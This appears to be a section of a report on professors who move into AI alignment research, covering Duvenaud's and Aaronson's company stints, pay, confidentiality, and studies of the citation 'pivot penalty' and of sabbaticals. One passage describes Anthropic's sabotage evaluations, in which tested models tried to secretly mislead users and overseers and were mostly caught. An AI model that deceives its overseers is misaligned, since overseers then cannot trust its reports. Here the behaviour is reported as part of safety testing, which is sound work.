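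Duvenaud already worked in machine learning, so moving into alignment was a smaller change for him. He joined the University of Toronto in 2016 and became known for work on neural networks that treat a calculation as a continuous process. In an interview recorded the week his stay at Anthropic ended, he told Filan that he and Roger Grosse had decided around 2017 to try to contribute to AI safety, and that both had taken on doctoral students. His time at Anthropic came out of that gradual shift. He does not say who approached whom.

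He had also been attending alignment workshops for years as a mainstream academic interested in the subject, and thought the community hoped he would join and "lend legitimacy". After his time at Anthropic, he felt for the first time that he had a serious body of technical work to talk about. His experience suggests that people in a new field can welcome established researchers long before they have anything to contribute, so being welcomed is a poor guide to whether they should stay.

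Duvenaud's CV dates his job at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024 and lists his Toronto post without a break. He calls his time there an extended sabbatical. By the summer of 2023 he had worked at Toronto long enough for a twelve-month sabbatical, but that would have left about five months to cover. He doesn't explain in the interview or the CV how he arranged the extra months or how Anthropic paid him.

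He was used to combining a professorship with company work, having been a faculty fellow at Element AI and a visiting researcher at Google, and he was advising Cohere, which develops language models. His role at Cohere ended the month he joined Anthropic. A later copy of his CV shows that he stopped advising the investment firm Radical Ventures the same month, perhaps to avoid conflicts of interest.

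#### Testing whether a model could mislead people

At Anthropic, Duvenaud led the five people on the Alignment Evaluations team. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, included commitments about the reliability of its safety tests. His team had to design tests of whether a model could secretly mislead its users or the people overseeing it.

The team first tested separate skills that a deceptive model might need. This worked badly because nobody knew how difficult to make each test, and the separate scores did not make a convincing case that a model was safe. A model that lacked one skill might still succeed by a route that did not require it. The team therefore moved to testing a whole task, with the model under the kind of supervision it would have in use.

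Including the supervision also keeps the tests useful for longer. When a more capable model passes a threshold, the company can keep the test and ask how much more oversight that model needs. The weakness, which Duvenaud acknowledges, is that somebody then has to make sure users provide that oversight.

The models the team tested tried to mislead people in fairly obvious ways, and the people mostly noticed. Duvenaud considered this a small amount of evidence compared with the public's long experience of using such models without trouble. He also called the results unsatisfying in several ways. The team had a deadline and published the tests with their known problems.

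The main paper, *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, appeared in October 2024, the month he left. His CV also lists him as a co-author of two other papers, one on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) and one on sycophancy (models telling users what they want to hear). Both appeared at major machine-learning conferences in 2024, so his months at Anthropic did not interrupt his publication record. A theorist or an economist could not count on that, because the company's papers may appear in venues their departments do not read.

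#### What he did with tenure

Duvenaud changed his research focus when he returned to Toronto. Anthropic's alignment research had been much smaller and more experimental when he arrived, but by the time he left, he thought many sensible people with good technical skills were doing it. He wanted to use his tenure and reputation to work on questions that nobody else had much incentive to study.

He chose to work on what happens to people if alignment succeeds. He co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and explained its argument in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The argument is that Western governments have treated their citizens fairly well for two or three centuries because they needed free and educated people to produce growth and military strength. Once AI systems do the work, governments and companies will no longer depend on ordinary people,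 and competition will favour those that spend less on them. Nobody has to intend this, and it can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

Economists object that people would still find work, since both sides can gain from trade even when one is worse at everything. Duvenaud accepts the principle but doubts that it would help much, because hiring and supervising a slow and unreliable human could cost more than the work is worth. Wiblin also objected that people would have loyal AI advisers to warn them, which Duvenaud considers the best reason for hope. However, people often see a disaster coming and still fail to act together, as before the First World War, and a government might not permit AI systems that help citizens organise against it.

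The disagreement is therefore about whether AI helps people coordinate more than it intensifies competition between them. Duvenaud admits that this is unclear, and he has struggled to think of a measurement that would settle it. More reliance on AI advice, for instance, could mean that people are gaining power or losing it. An assistant professor would take a considerable risk by building a career on such a question, so working on it seems a proper use of tenure.

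Duvenaud has continued this work. Forethought's *politics and power post automation* notes that he organised a workshop on how civilisation might settle down after AI matches human abilities. His profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as an associate professor at Toronto and gives his main subject as keeping states and institutions aligned with human interests. His profile at LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, adds that he is a director of the AI Safety Foundation and a co-director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, where he holds a chair. His CV lists the chair's value as 500,000 Canadian dollars.

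His leave was a success by the usual measure, since he led a team, published and returned to a better position. But a funder who had paid for it to gain a professor of alignment would have mixed feelings, because his main research now starts from the assumption that other people have solved alignment.

### Keeping both jobs, or leaving for good

Not every professor returns full-time. Grosse holds his Toronto and Anthropic posts at the same time. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, seems to have a similar arrangement with OpenAI. A post on the blog Windows on Theory, apparently from 2026 and most likely by Barak, includes a notice that its opinions "do not represent OpenAI or Harvard". The notice suggests that he has ties to both, but it doesn't show how he divides his time or whether Harvard has given him leave.

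Jared Kaplan, the physicist who left Johns Hopkins and co-founded Anthropic, is the only one of these five from outside computer science and the only one who gave up university work altogether. Five cases are too few to connect the two facts, particularly as founding a company is a much larger commitment than visiting one.

| Professor | Home field and university | Company | Time at the company | Position afterwards |
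|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Quantum complexity theory, UT Austin | OpenAI | June 2022 to summer 2024 | Returned; leads a group on theory and alignment |
| Duvenaud | Machine learning, Toronto | Anthropic | June 2023 to October 2024 | Returned; mainly studies AI's effects on institutions |
| Grosse | Machine learning, Toronto | Anthropic | From 2024 or earlier, continuing in August 2026 | Holds both posts |
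| Barak (probably) | Theoretical computer science, Harvard | OpenAI | Apparently current in 2026 | Seems to hold both posts |
| Kaplan | Physics, Johns Hopkins | Anthropic | Since he co-founded it | Left academic life |

### What the companies pay

Aaronson told a reader of his blog in 2024 that he was a temporary contractor with no equity in the company, but he has not said how much he was paid. Equity can be worth more than salary at a company whose value is rising quickly, so a visitor without equity may earn much less than a permanent colleague doing similar work.

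The stipend for Anthropic's fellows programme would come to about $200,000 over a full year. The professor in the earlier examples earns $180,000 for nine months, or $240,000 if grants also pay for the summer at the same rate. A company that pays beginners at a rate of $200,000 a year would presumably offer an experienced professor more. Most professors are therefore unlikely to lose money by going to a large AI company, whereas they probably would at nearly all the visiting programmes.

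The company has less salary to match if the professor keeps part of the university post. If UT Austin paid the example professor for 30% of a full-time job, the company would need to add $126,000 to the university's $54,000 to make up the usual nine-month salary. A professor should also ask about health insurance and pension contributions, which a contractor may have to arrange alone.

Aaronson says that pay did not persuade him. If other theorists are like him, a company or funder that wants to recruit them would do better to look for a problem that suits each one than to offer more money. Leike looked for one that suited Aaronson by letter and conversation, which cost OpenAI very little.

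### Secrecy and the freedom to criticise

A company can restrict what a visiting professor says through a non-disclosure agreement, which covers confidential information, or a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company. A non-disparagement agreement is much harder to reconcile with an academic's job because it can cover opinions based entirely on public facts.

Aaronson signed the first kind when he joined. In May 2024, when OpenAI's terms for departing staff were in the news, a reader asked whether he had also signed the second. He replied that as far as he knew he had not, and that he was under no agreement whose existence he couldn't mention. He has written that he never wants to have to censor what he says about the central problems he works on.

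Another reader, citing an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, described the concern at the time that employees leaving OpenAI would have to sign an agreement or forfeit their equity. Aaronson was a contractor and had no equity to forfeit. A professor negotiating for equity has good reason to read the conditions on leaving as carefully as the amount, because shares that can be lost by speaking out are a poor bargain for someone whose reputation depends on being free to do so.

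Confidentiality did not stop Aaronson from explaining the watermark on a podcast, including the formula, while he was still at OpenAI. Theory may be unusually easy to share because it reveals little about how a company's products work. Duvenaud's research needed Anthropic's models, but the company still published it. In both cases, the public sees only the work that the company was willing to release, and cannot tell from the published record how much was withheld.

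### Whether a professor's name helps the company too much

When Aaronson announced his leave, some people suggested that OpenAI only wanted to be able to say he was working on the problem. He answered that he could not prove them wrong and that they would have to judge him by his work. But he had been impressed by how seriously the people he met took his questions.

Two years later, Aaronson reported that he had never seen a room where OpenAI's leaders laughed at those who believed the talk about safety. A reader, John Schilling, asked why anyone would speak candidly to him if such a room existed. Aaronson conceded that he could not rule this out but thought it much more likely that nearly everyone at the company believed in its mission. He also acknowledged that he had mixed mostly with people who cared about safety. His testimony is some evidence that his colleagues were sincere, but it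 is weak evidence about decisions made by people he seldom met.

Another commenter observed that technology companies often keep a "science project", work that exists mainly to satisfy valued technical staff. The watermark gives that suggestion some support, because OpenAI funded the research and built a prototype but declined to release it, partly for commercial reasons. But the work was hardly for show, since OpenAI also gave Aaronson an engineer and a competitor later deployed a very similar scheme.

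Duvenaud, whose tests supported Anthropic's claims about its own models, faces a different form of the problem. Filan asked him how worried an ordinary user of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, should be. Duvenaud, who had left the company only that week, began to answer as "we", then stopped and said that he did not want to speak for Anthropic. The episode is minor, but a professor who goes straight from testing a company's models to advising the public about them will have to make the same correction many times.

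Publishing the methods and their faults, as Duvenaud's team did, is the best defence available because outsiders can then judge the tests without trusting the people who ran them. This does not help when a company withholds the results. Professors who care about this could ask before they arrive who decides on publication and whether they may say publicly that they disagreed.

### When the team or the plan changes

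Aaronson was lucky with his timing. If his bosses had resigned six months into a one-year leave, he could have spent the rest of it under managers with no interest in complexity theory, after using up his university's goodwill. A visitor with tenure still has a livelihood when a company reorganises, but can lose the project.

How much of a project visitors can continue after they leave depends on what they can take with them. Aaronson could keep working on his mathematical questions in Austin, but he had no control over whether ChatGPT carried a watermark. Duvenaud said the later development of his team's tests was out of his hands. Experimentalists who need a company's unreleased models lose the most when they leave, so they would be wise to plan some work that uses public models.

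Professors can also keep extending their leave and eventually resign. Aaronson's one-year leave became two, and Duvenaud stayed longer than an ordinary sabbatical. University limits on leave determine when a professor must choose between returning and resigning, but by then the company may be offering more money, better computing and colleagues who all work on the same subject.

Aaronson kept strong reasons to return to his university. He lived in Texas throughout, saw his students every week or so, still ran a research centre, and had no equity in OpenAI. Duvenaud also returned to a professorship, with a new chair. A professor who moves the family to San Francisco, sends the students to other supervisors and accepts shares that vest over four years has made a different decision from Aaronson's, even if the university still classifies it as leave.

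## Statistical studies of scientists who change subject

Statistical studies follow thousands or even millions of scientists, including many who achieved little by changing subject, so they give a better idea of the usual downsides than Aaronson's and Duvenaud's accounts do. Economists have estimated how much a funder must pay to move a scientist's research in a new direction and how the move affects the scientist's citations. But none of these studies is specifically about alignment, and most of the scientists in them chose for themselves whether to change.

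### What it costs to redirect a scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, sometimes invites grant applications on a topic it has chosen. Scientists can ignore these invitations and seek ordinary grants for topics of their own. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used their choices to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on.

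According to ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a summary for general readers, Myers used NIH grant data from 2002 to 2009. For each scientist and each funding call, he measured how much the abstracts of the scientist's earlier papers used the terms in the call's research objectives. This measure is sensible within medicine, but it can exaggerate the distance between fields that study similar problems under different names. An economist's papers on employees with hidden motives may share few words with a paper on deceptive AI models.

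Scientists' decisions to apply for grants can be used to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change subject. As an invented example, suppose a funding call worth $1 million attracts one in ten of the scientists already working on its topic, but only one in twenty of those whose work is slightly further away. If a similar call worth $2 million attracts one in ten of the more distant group, the extra $1 million roughly makes up for the distance. The real calculation is harder because a larger award also attracts more competitors, which lowers everyone's chance of winning. Myers therefore used a model in which scientists take their rivals' likely decisions into account.

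Myers found that switching costs are large. The American Economic Association, in a note on the article, reports that scientists responded much more to calls that were close to their ongoing work. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation. Myers calls one standard deviation a qualitatively small difference. The figures imply an increase from about $333,000 to $1.33 million a year.

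In the abstract of the published article, Myers gives no dollar figure and writes that even a small change requires a substantial amount of funding "in expectation". Applicants do not know whether they will win, so they value a grant at less than its full amount. If one applicant in five wins, a grant must be worth $5 million to give each applicant an expected $1 million. The draft's figure therefore shows the rough scale of the cost in medical research, not the exact amount a funder would have to offer.

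In the published version, Myers estimates that more productive scientists pursue targeted calls, which may more than offset the additional cost. In the draft, he had described the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as quite similar. The benefit he identifies comes from who applies, so it does not show that changing direction makes a scientist more productive.

Anqi Liu's $94,600 grant is less than a tenth of $1 million, but it only had to pay for time to explore a new topic, whereas an NIH grant has to pay for a whole project. Myers also estimated what it would take to move scientists in general, while alignment funders can wait for people who want to move, as Aaronson did once he had a suitable problem. A small grant may be enough for such a volunteer, but Myers's results suggest that adding a few thousand dollars to a stipend would not produce many more volunteers.

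#### Whether better grant terms would help

A funder could instead change the size or length of its grants. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed research-active professors at the main American research universities. They asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant of a randomly chosen size and length and choose how it would change their research. The options included taking more risks, working faster, expanding current projects and pursuing projects less related to their current work.

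When professors were asked what they would do with hypothetical grants, longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants made them more likely to expand their existing work, while smaller ones made them more likely to explore. This is encouraging for anyone planning a modest grant for a professor to try alignment, but the effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30%, about as much as funders realistically might, changed the chance of choosing a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points.

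Myers and Tham found that researchers cared much more about the size of a grant than its length. On average, researchers would give up about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year. The median grant at their universities was $300,000 over three years. Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of a grant matter mainly because they affect who applies.

Studies of real grants have sometimes found larger differences. Azoulay and colleagues, whose 2011 study Myers and Tham discuss, compared leading biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with others funded by the NIH. Howard Hughes grants were larger and longer, with fewer conditions. Scientists who held them changed direction more often and produced more high-impact papers, but also more low-impact ones. It is difficult to tell which grant terms made the difference, or how much of it came from how the scientists were chosen.

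### How far a scientist has moved

The harm to a scientist's career is easier to study because published papers leave a record. In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured how far scientists moved from their earlier work and how often others cited the new papers. The revised version, *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015.

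They call a move away from one's earlier research a pivot and measure it from the journals that a scientist cites. They count how often each journal appears in the references of the author's papers from the previous three years, then do the same for the new paper. Each set of counts forms a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each journal. The size of the pivot is one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

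pivot = 1 − (past · new) / (‖past‖ × ‖new‖)

The dot means multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding the results. The double bars mean the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A pivot of 0 means the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and a pivot of 1 means it cites none of them.

Suppose a professor's recent papers cite journal A eight times and journal B twice, and the new paper cites A once and a new journal, C, four times. Only A appears in both lists, so the numerator is 8 × 1 = 8. The lengths are √(8² + 2²) = √68 and √(1² + 4²) = √17, and their product is √1,156 = 34. The pivot is 1 − 8/34, or about 0.76.

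If the same paper had cited A four times and C once, the pivot would have been 1 − 32/34, or about 0.06. A professor can therefore write about something new and still make only a small pivot, if the paper mostly cites literature they already use.

High scores are fairly common, because even people who stay in one field vary the journals they cite. Among papers from 2020 that were not about Covid-19, the median pivot was 0.60, so the professor's 0.76 is above the median but not extraordinary. Aaronson's move from quantum computing would probably score high and Duvenaud's move within machine learning would probably score much lower, though nobody seems to have calculated either.

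### What happens to citations

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. The hit rate fell steadily as pivots grew larger. They found similar declines in patents and in several measures that do not depend on citations by other scientists.

| Outcome | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that are hits | 7.4% | 2.2% |
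| Chance of a hit, compared with the same researcher's other papers | 2.1 percentage points higher | 1.8 percentage points lower |
| Patents in the top 5% by citations | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| Chance that a patent later cites the paper | Used as the baseline | 43% lower |
| Market value of a patented invention | Used as the baseline | 29% lower |

The second row is the most useful to a professor considering a move. People who make large pivots might be less successful scientists to begin with, in which case the first row would be weak evidence of what a move does. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with one another, the gap between the smallest and largest pivots shrank from 5.2 percentage points to 3.9, so about three-quarters of it remained.

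The expected loss for one person over one year is modest. If a professor writes four papers during and after a sabbatical, moving all four from the smallest pivots to the largest would reduce the expected number of hits by about 0.16, or one hit for every six professors who do this. A tenured professor can probably tolerate that loss, but the hit count understates the damage, because high-pivot papers received fewer citations throughout the distribution, including among papers that were never likely to be hits.

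The penalty appeared in 93% of the 154 fields and grew over time in 88% of them. High-pivot preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them) were also less likely to reach publication. So a visitor who spends a semester on a single alignment paper risks having nothing to list on the next annual review.

#### Reputation and expertise

Newcomers could do badly because readers in the new field have never heard of them or because their work is weaker. The two explanations call for different remedies. If being unknown were the only problem, a professor could reduce it by publishing where readers already know them.

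Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers by the same researcher in the same journal. In the *Nature* version, the relationship between larger pivots and lower impact was 26% less steep within a journal than overall (28% in the preprint). Familiar readers therefore seem to help, but most of the penalty remains. Investors and inventors, who presumably care less about academic reputation, also used high-pivot work less.

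The penalty for changing subject depended only slightly on career stage. It was somewhat larger for senior researchers, as one would expect if they have more reputation to leave behind, but it was already large very early in a career.

Expertise seems to explain more. Hill and colleagues looked at which earlier works each paper cited together. High-pivot papers contained more unusual combinations, so the newcomers did bring something new. But they contained fewer of the conventional combinations that experienced researchers in a field rely on, and earlier research had found that high-impact papers usually contain mostly conventional combinations and a few unusual ones. A physicist who has not read the standard alignment papers could easily write a paper with unusual combinations but too few conventional ones.

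Hill and colleagues found that high-pivot papers are even scarcer among the top 1% and top 0.1% of papers by citations. Judging by citations, at least, a funder cannot justify paying for large pivots by assuming that a few extremely successful papers will make up for the rest.

### When events push scientists into a new field

Researchers who choose to pivot may differ from those who stay. Some have run out of ideas in their old field, and others have an unusually good idea for the new one. Hill and colleagues therefore examined events outside researchers' control, including cases where earlier findings turned out to be wrong or unreliable, which pushed people who had relied on them to look for other topics. Those researchers then made unusually large pivots, and the penalty persisted.

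Covid-19 drew researchers into a new subject on a far larger scale. Papers about it in 2020 had a median pivot of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers. Larger pivots still went with markedly lower impact, despite the urgency of the problem and the worldwide attention to it. This is a warning for alignment, because a problem's importance does not by itself make newcomers good at solving it.

The comparison is imperfect because Covid researchers often had to produce results within months, while a professor planning a sabbatical has at least a year to read. Scientists also chose whether to work on Covid, even though they did not choose the pandemic. These events strengthen the case that pivoting itself lowers impact, but they are weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would be.

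Hill and colleagues also found the penalty across different kinds of collaboration and funding, and among both more and less productive researchers. A professor therefore cannot assume that a co-author or a grant will remove it. The co-author's expertise and what the grant pays for may still matter, because broad categories such as "funded" can hide those differences.

### The cost at the start of a career

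If the penalty came only from losing an established position, people at the start of a career should escape it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree.

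Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between the two subjects by comparing the vocabulary of abstracts published in each. Physics and astronomy, for instance, were 0.32 apart, and psychology and neuroscience 0.64. These distances also run from 0 towards 1, but they are between whole disciplines, so they cannot be compared with the scores of individual papers in Hill and colleagues' study.

The average change of subject lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points. The university accepted 15% of applications, so this is a relative reduction of 5.3%, about the same effect as lowering an undergraduate grade average by 0.06 points on a four-point scale. The estimate controls for grades, test scores, the rank of the applicant's earlier university and competition for places in the same programme that year. The disadvantage is much smaller than the one Hill and colleagues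 found in publishing.

Applicants who changed subject were penalised less if one of their referees published in the field they wanted to enter. The penalty per unit of distance fell by about three-quarters, from 0.035 to 0.009. The difference was statistically significant on the two alternative measures of distance but not on the main one. The pattern fits the idea that a selection committee trusts newcomers more when someone it recognises can vouch for them. Established researchers looking for a host could therefore first work with someone in alignment who would then recommend them.

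After admission, students who had made an average change of subject graduated at a rate 10.7% lower, at any point in the programme, than similar students who had stayed in theirs. They may have taken longer, or more of them may have left. A professor on sabbatical has no degree to finish, but the result suggests that people without the usual training need extra time, even when young and studying full-time.

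Changing subject made no clear difference to the students' publications or citations, either on average or among the top performers. The evidence here is weaker because Xiang and colleagues matched students to publication records by name and counted the 28.4% they could not find as having published nothing, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also had publication results only for students who enrolled. If admissions committees had already rejected the applicants most likely to struggle, changing subject harms output more than these results suggest.

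Doctoral applicants have little reputation or professional network to lose, so the study supports the view that missing knowledge accounts for part of the penalty. It is much weaker evidence of how large the penalty would be for a professor, who has decades of research experience but perhaps only one semester to learn the field.

### Evidence in favour of changing topic

Other studies report better results for scientists who change subject. *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science* (Yang, 2025) examined 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers from 1950 to 2020. According to *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), its main result was that one standard deviation more topic switching made papers 39% more likely to be disruptive. If 20 papers in 100 were disruptive to begin with, that would raise the number to about 28.

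A paper is disruptive in this sense if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, as if it had replaced that work. The measure depends on what else the later papers cite, so a paper can be disruptive without being popular. This helps explain how the findings of Yang and of Hill and colleagues could both be right. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* summarises another study, which found that highly disruptive papers increasingly fail to attract many citations. So a professor who changes topic may do more original work and get less credit for it.

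Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from disruption scores. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of whether disruptiveness has changed over time. Most report a decline, and one possible reason is that scientists now switch topics less. But Petersen and colleagues argue in one of the listed studies that the trend is close to noise after statistical controls. Three of the list's compilers had made the best-known claim of a decline, so they are not neutral judges of the objections.

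Studies disagree on whether scientists switch topics more or less than they used to. Yang found a decline, whereas Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that researchers now switch more often. They identified each scientist's topics by grouping papers that shared references, so they and Yang may have been counting different things. They also found that frequent switching in the first twelve years of a career was associated with lower overall output, but most professors eligible for a sabbatical are past that stage.

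Scientists with long careers face a similar trade-off. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) follows 87,419 scientists who published for at least 40 years. Those who explored the most fields were consistently more likely to produce highly disruptive papers than those who explored the fewest, but they published substantially fewer papers a year. The sample leaves out anyone who changed field and then had to abandon research before reaching 40 years, so its findings apply better to tenured professors than to researchers without a permanent post.

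Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* reports a finding that conflicts more directly with the pivot penalty. Jia and colleagues compared scientists' earlier and later papers and found that, among those who had changed topic, a larger change was associated with higher-impact later work. Hill and colleagues judged each paper against the previous three years, so they mostly recorded what happens soon after a move. Both findings could be true if scientists' first papers in a new field do badly and their later ones do well. People who made a large change and failed may also have stopped publishing, which would make large changes look more successful than they were.

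#### When staying put is the mistake

Machine learning is an exception that matters more to alignment than an average across all of science. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studies the years when deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, transformed the field. Scientists who stayed with their existing topics were cited less than others.

The persistent scientists were cited less even than others working on the same topic, in the same year and at the same conference, so a choice of unfashionable topics explains only part of the effect. Comparing papers only with others on the same topic reduced the effect by about a fifth, and allowing for how quickly each topic was growing hardly changed it. People who moved around apparently brought something to a topic that those who stayed did not.

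The scientists in this study already published at machine-learning conferences, so they could change topic without retraining. Duvenaud's move resembles theirs, but a biologist's or historian's would not. The result is a good reason for machine-learning professors to worry less about citations when they try alignment, but it offers little reassurance to researchers in more distant fields.

### Whether the penalty applies to alignment

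Citations are a poor measure of whether a paper is useful to alignment. A professor's short paper exposing a flaw in a widely used safety test may do a great deal of good but get few citations, and a fashionable benchmark can collect hundreds of citations while measuring the wrong thing. However, the decline in patents and market value shows that the penalty for changing subject extends to at least some forms of practical use, so it would be unwise to assume that newcomers' alignment papers are more useful than their citations suggest.

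The field's youth could reduce the penalty for changing subject. Newcomers have fewer years of literature to catch up on than in an old field, and fewer established experts to compete with. But much of the field's knowledge is not yet in textbooks, so newcomers may depend more on being in the same building as people who have it. Hill and colleagues found the penalty in nearly all of the 154 fields they studied, but did not test whether it is smaller in new ones.

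Their measure is also awkward for alignment because it treats a change in the journals one cites as a change in subject. A complexity theorist who proves a theorem about neural networks might cite many new sources while using the same skills as before, so the measure would overstate how far they had moved. It would understate the move of a machine-learning researcher who cites the same conferences but takes up a question that requires quite different judgement.

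Another difference is that alignment programmes select their visitors, often for a particular skill or idea, while the millions of papers in the pivot study include some by people who drifted into new subjects without help. Good selection should reduce the penalty. But programmes could also attract professors whose own research has stalled, and a committee may find it hard to identify them from a proposal.

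Most of the data also predate the AI tools researchers now use. The citation results only cover papers up to 2015, when no chatbot could explain an unfamiliar method or write working code for an experiment. These tools might help with the knowledge newcomers lack, but they might also make it easier to write a plausible paper on a subject the author does not understand.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) offers early evidence that suggests senior researchers are moving further than before. The average pivot of authors at an advanced career stage rose about 15%, from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while that of junior authors stayed fairly stable. The rise was most prominent in the physical sciences, which here include computer science and mathematics. The timing fits the arrival of language models, but that alone does not show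 that the models caused the increase, and the figures do not show whether the penalty for moving has fallen.

### Planning a stay with a smaller penalty

What follows is inference from studies of other fields, and nobody has tested it on professors entering alignment.

These studies most clearly suggest that researchers should choose a first problem close to their existing expertise. In the example with journals A, B and C, a paper that took four of its five references from the familiar journal had a pivot of 0.06 instead of 0.76. A statistician might begin by studying how much a safety evaluation can prove from a limited number of tests, and leave the inner workings of neural networks for later. Visiting programmes could ask applicants which part of the proposed work they already know how to do.

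If everyone stays close to what they know, however, the field may get statistics papers relabelled as alignment research and miss the more original work that Yang associates with switching topics. A reasonable compromise is for researchers to keep their methods and change the question. This also fits the pattern in which successful papers add a small unusual element to a mostly conventional basis.

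A colleague who knows the field could supply the conventional part. The doctoral study gives some support for this, since having a referee in the new field seemed to offset most of the disadvantage in admissions. Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot* lists funding and a mentor in the new field as the two keys to a successful change. Constellation provides no mentors, so a professor new to alignment would benefit from finding a collaborator before arriving. Adding a co-author is unlikely to be enough on its own, because the penalty persisted across collaborations.

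Professors should also plan for more than one paper. If the professor in the example wrote a second paper with the same references as the first, its pivot would be 0.40, and a third paper's would be 0.21, because the earlier alignment papers would by then be part of the professor's past work. The pivot would fall more slowly for someone with many recent publications, and a lower pivot does not guarantee more citations. Still, a professor who writes one alignment paper and returns to the old subject makes the largest pivot and gets little use from what they learned. A funder could reserve part of the money for a second project at the home university.

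Funders who want scientists from distant fields will have to pay more per person or recruit fewer people. Approaching people one at a time, as Leike approached Aaronson, would probably be cheaper than issuing a general call with a slightly larger stipend. Small exploratory grants fit the survey results, though the effects were modest. Longer support is more likely to encourage risk-taking among tenured researchers than among untenured ones.

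Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that *Nature* responded to the study with an editorial calling for universities and funders to encourage researchers who explore new fields. A department could agree before a sabbatical not to count a temporary fall in citations against the professor at the next review. This would cost the department nothing in salary, and some professors might value it more than another month's stipend.

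## Comparison studies of sabbaticals and of professors who leave for industry

A professor who comes back from leave with a new project might have started it anyway. One way to find out is to follow similar people who stayed at work over the same period. Researchers have done this for professors on sabbatical, for the colleagues of academics on loan to a government funder, and for the students of professors who went to companies. These studies are good evidence of how time away affects a professor and a department, but they do not measure whether anyone took up a new field and stayed in it.

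### What a sabbatical does for the person who takes it

Davidson, Eden and colleagues (2010), in *Sabbatical Leave*, followed faculty members at ten universities in Israel, New Zealand and the United States who took sabbaticals between 2000 and 2002. They matched each one with a colleague of the same department, rank, sex and seniority who was not on leave that year. Both filled in a questionnaire shortly before the leave, in the middle of it, and in the middle of the semester after it. Both members of 129 pairs completed all three questionnaires. Their average age was 56, and they had about 17 years of service, so they were established researchers as this report uses the term.

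The questionnaires covered stress, burnout, positive feelings such as enthusiasm, and life satisfaction. Respondents also reported how much they had recently gained or lost of twelve "resources", including professional knowledge, energy, free time and people to learn from.

| Average score | On leave: before | During | After | Colleagues: before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 2.78 | 1.90 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 2.82 |
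| Burnout | 2.36 | 1.28 | 2.17 | 2.30 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Positive feelings | 3.38 | 3.63 | 3.30 | 3.24 | 3.25 | 3.27 |
| Life satisfaction | 3.66 | 3.85 | 3.62 | 3.49 | 3.42 | 3.35 |
| Resources gained | 4.33 | 13.15 | 4.70 | 3.23 | 3.29 | 3.30 |

Stress was the only score that clearly stayed better after the leave. It fell by 0.88 during the leave and was still 0.18 below its starting point in the following semester, which is about a fifth of the original drop. The other scores returned to roughly their starting levels. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the sabbatical also protected people from a decline in life satisfaction, because the comparison group's life satisfaction fell over the same period. The evidence for this is weak, because the two groups' changes did not differ significantly.

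A funder therefore can't justify paying for an alignment sabbatical by the rest it provides. The case has to depend on what the professor learns and does afterwards, which Davidson and colleagues did not measure. They did not count publications or grants, and their averages combine professional knowledge with things like free time. They also did not separate people who used the leave to learn a new field from people who used it to finish a book. They cite earlier research in which academics believed that their performance improved after a sabbatical, but professors who have just had a year away paid for by their university are not impartial judges of its benefits.

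The sample may also be unusual, because Davidson and colleagues approached 819 people going on leave and fewer than one in six ended up in the final comparison. All the participants knew that the study was about sabbaticals, which could have influenced their answers. The design is still much better than asking people afterwards whether they enjoyed their leave.

#### Which leaves helped more

Davidson and colleagues also compared people on leave with one another, in a larger group of 248. Detachment made the most consistent difference. They measured it by how much people's activities differed from their usual job, how little contact they had with the workplace and how rarely they thought about it. People above the median for detachment gained more resources during the leave (15.96 against 10.68), and only they had lower stress and burnout after the leave than before it.

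This lasting benefit is less impressive than it sounds, because the detached group started with more stress and burnout and so had more room to improve. After the leave, both groups had an average stress score of 2.59 and almost identical burnout scores.

A professor learning a new field would probably be more detached than one writing up old results, because the work is different. Keeping a research group going reduces detachment. Aaronson spent a day and a half a week on his students and research centre, which was good for them, but on this evidence it may have made the leave less of a break. A fixed weekly meeting with doctoral students and no committee email seems a reasonable compromise.

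Stress and burnout also fell more for people who had the autonomy to decide how long to work, whom to spend time with and when to stop. For well-being, at least, this favours a residency in which professors direct their own research over a secondment to work on a government's priorities.

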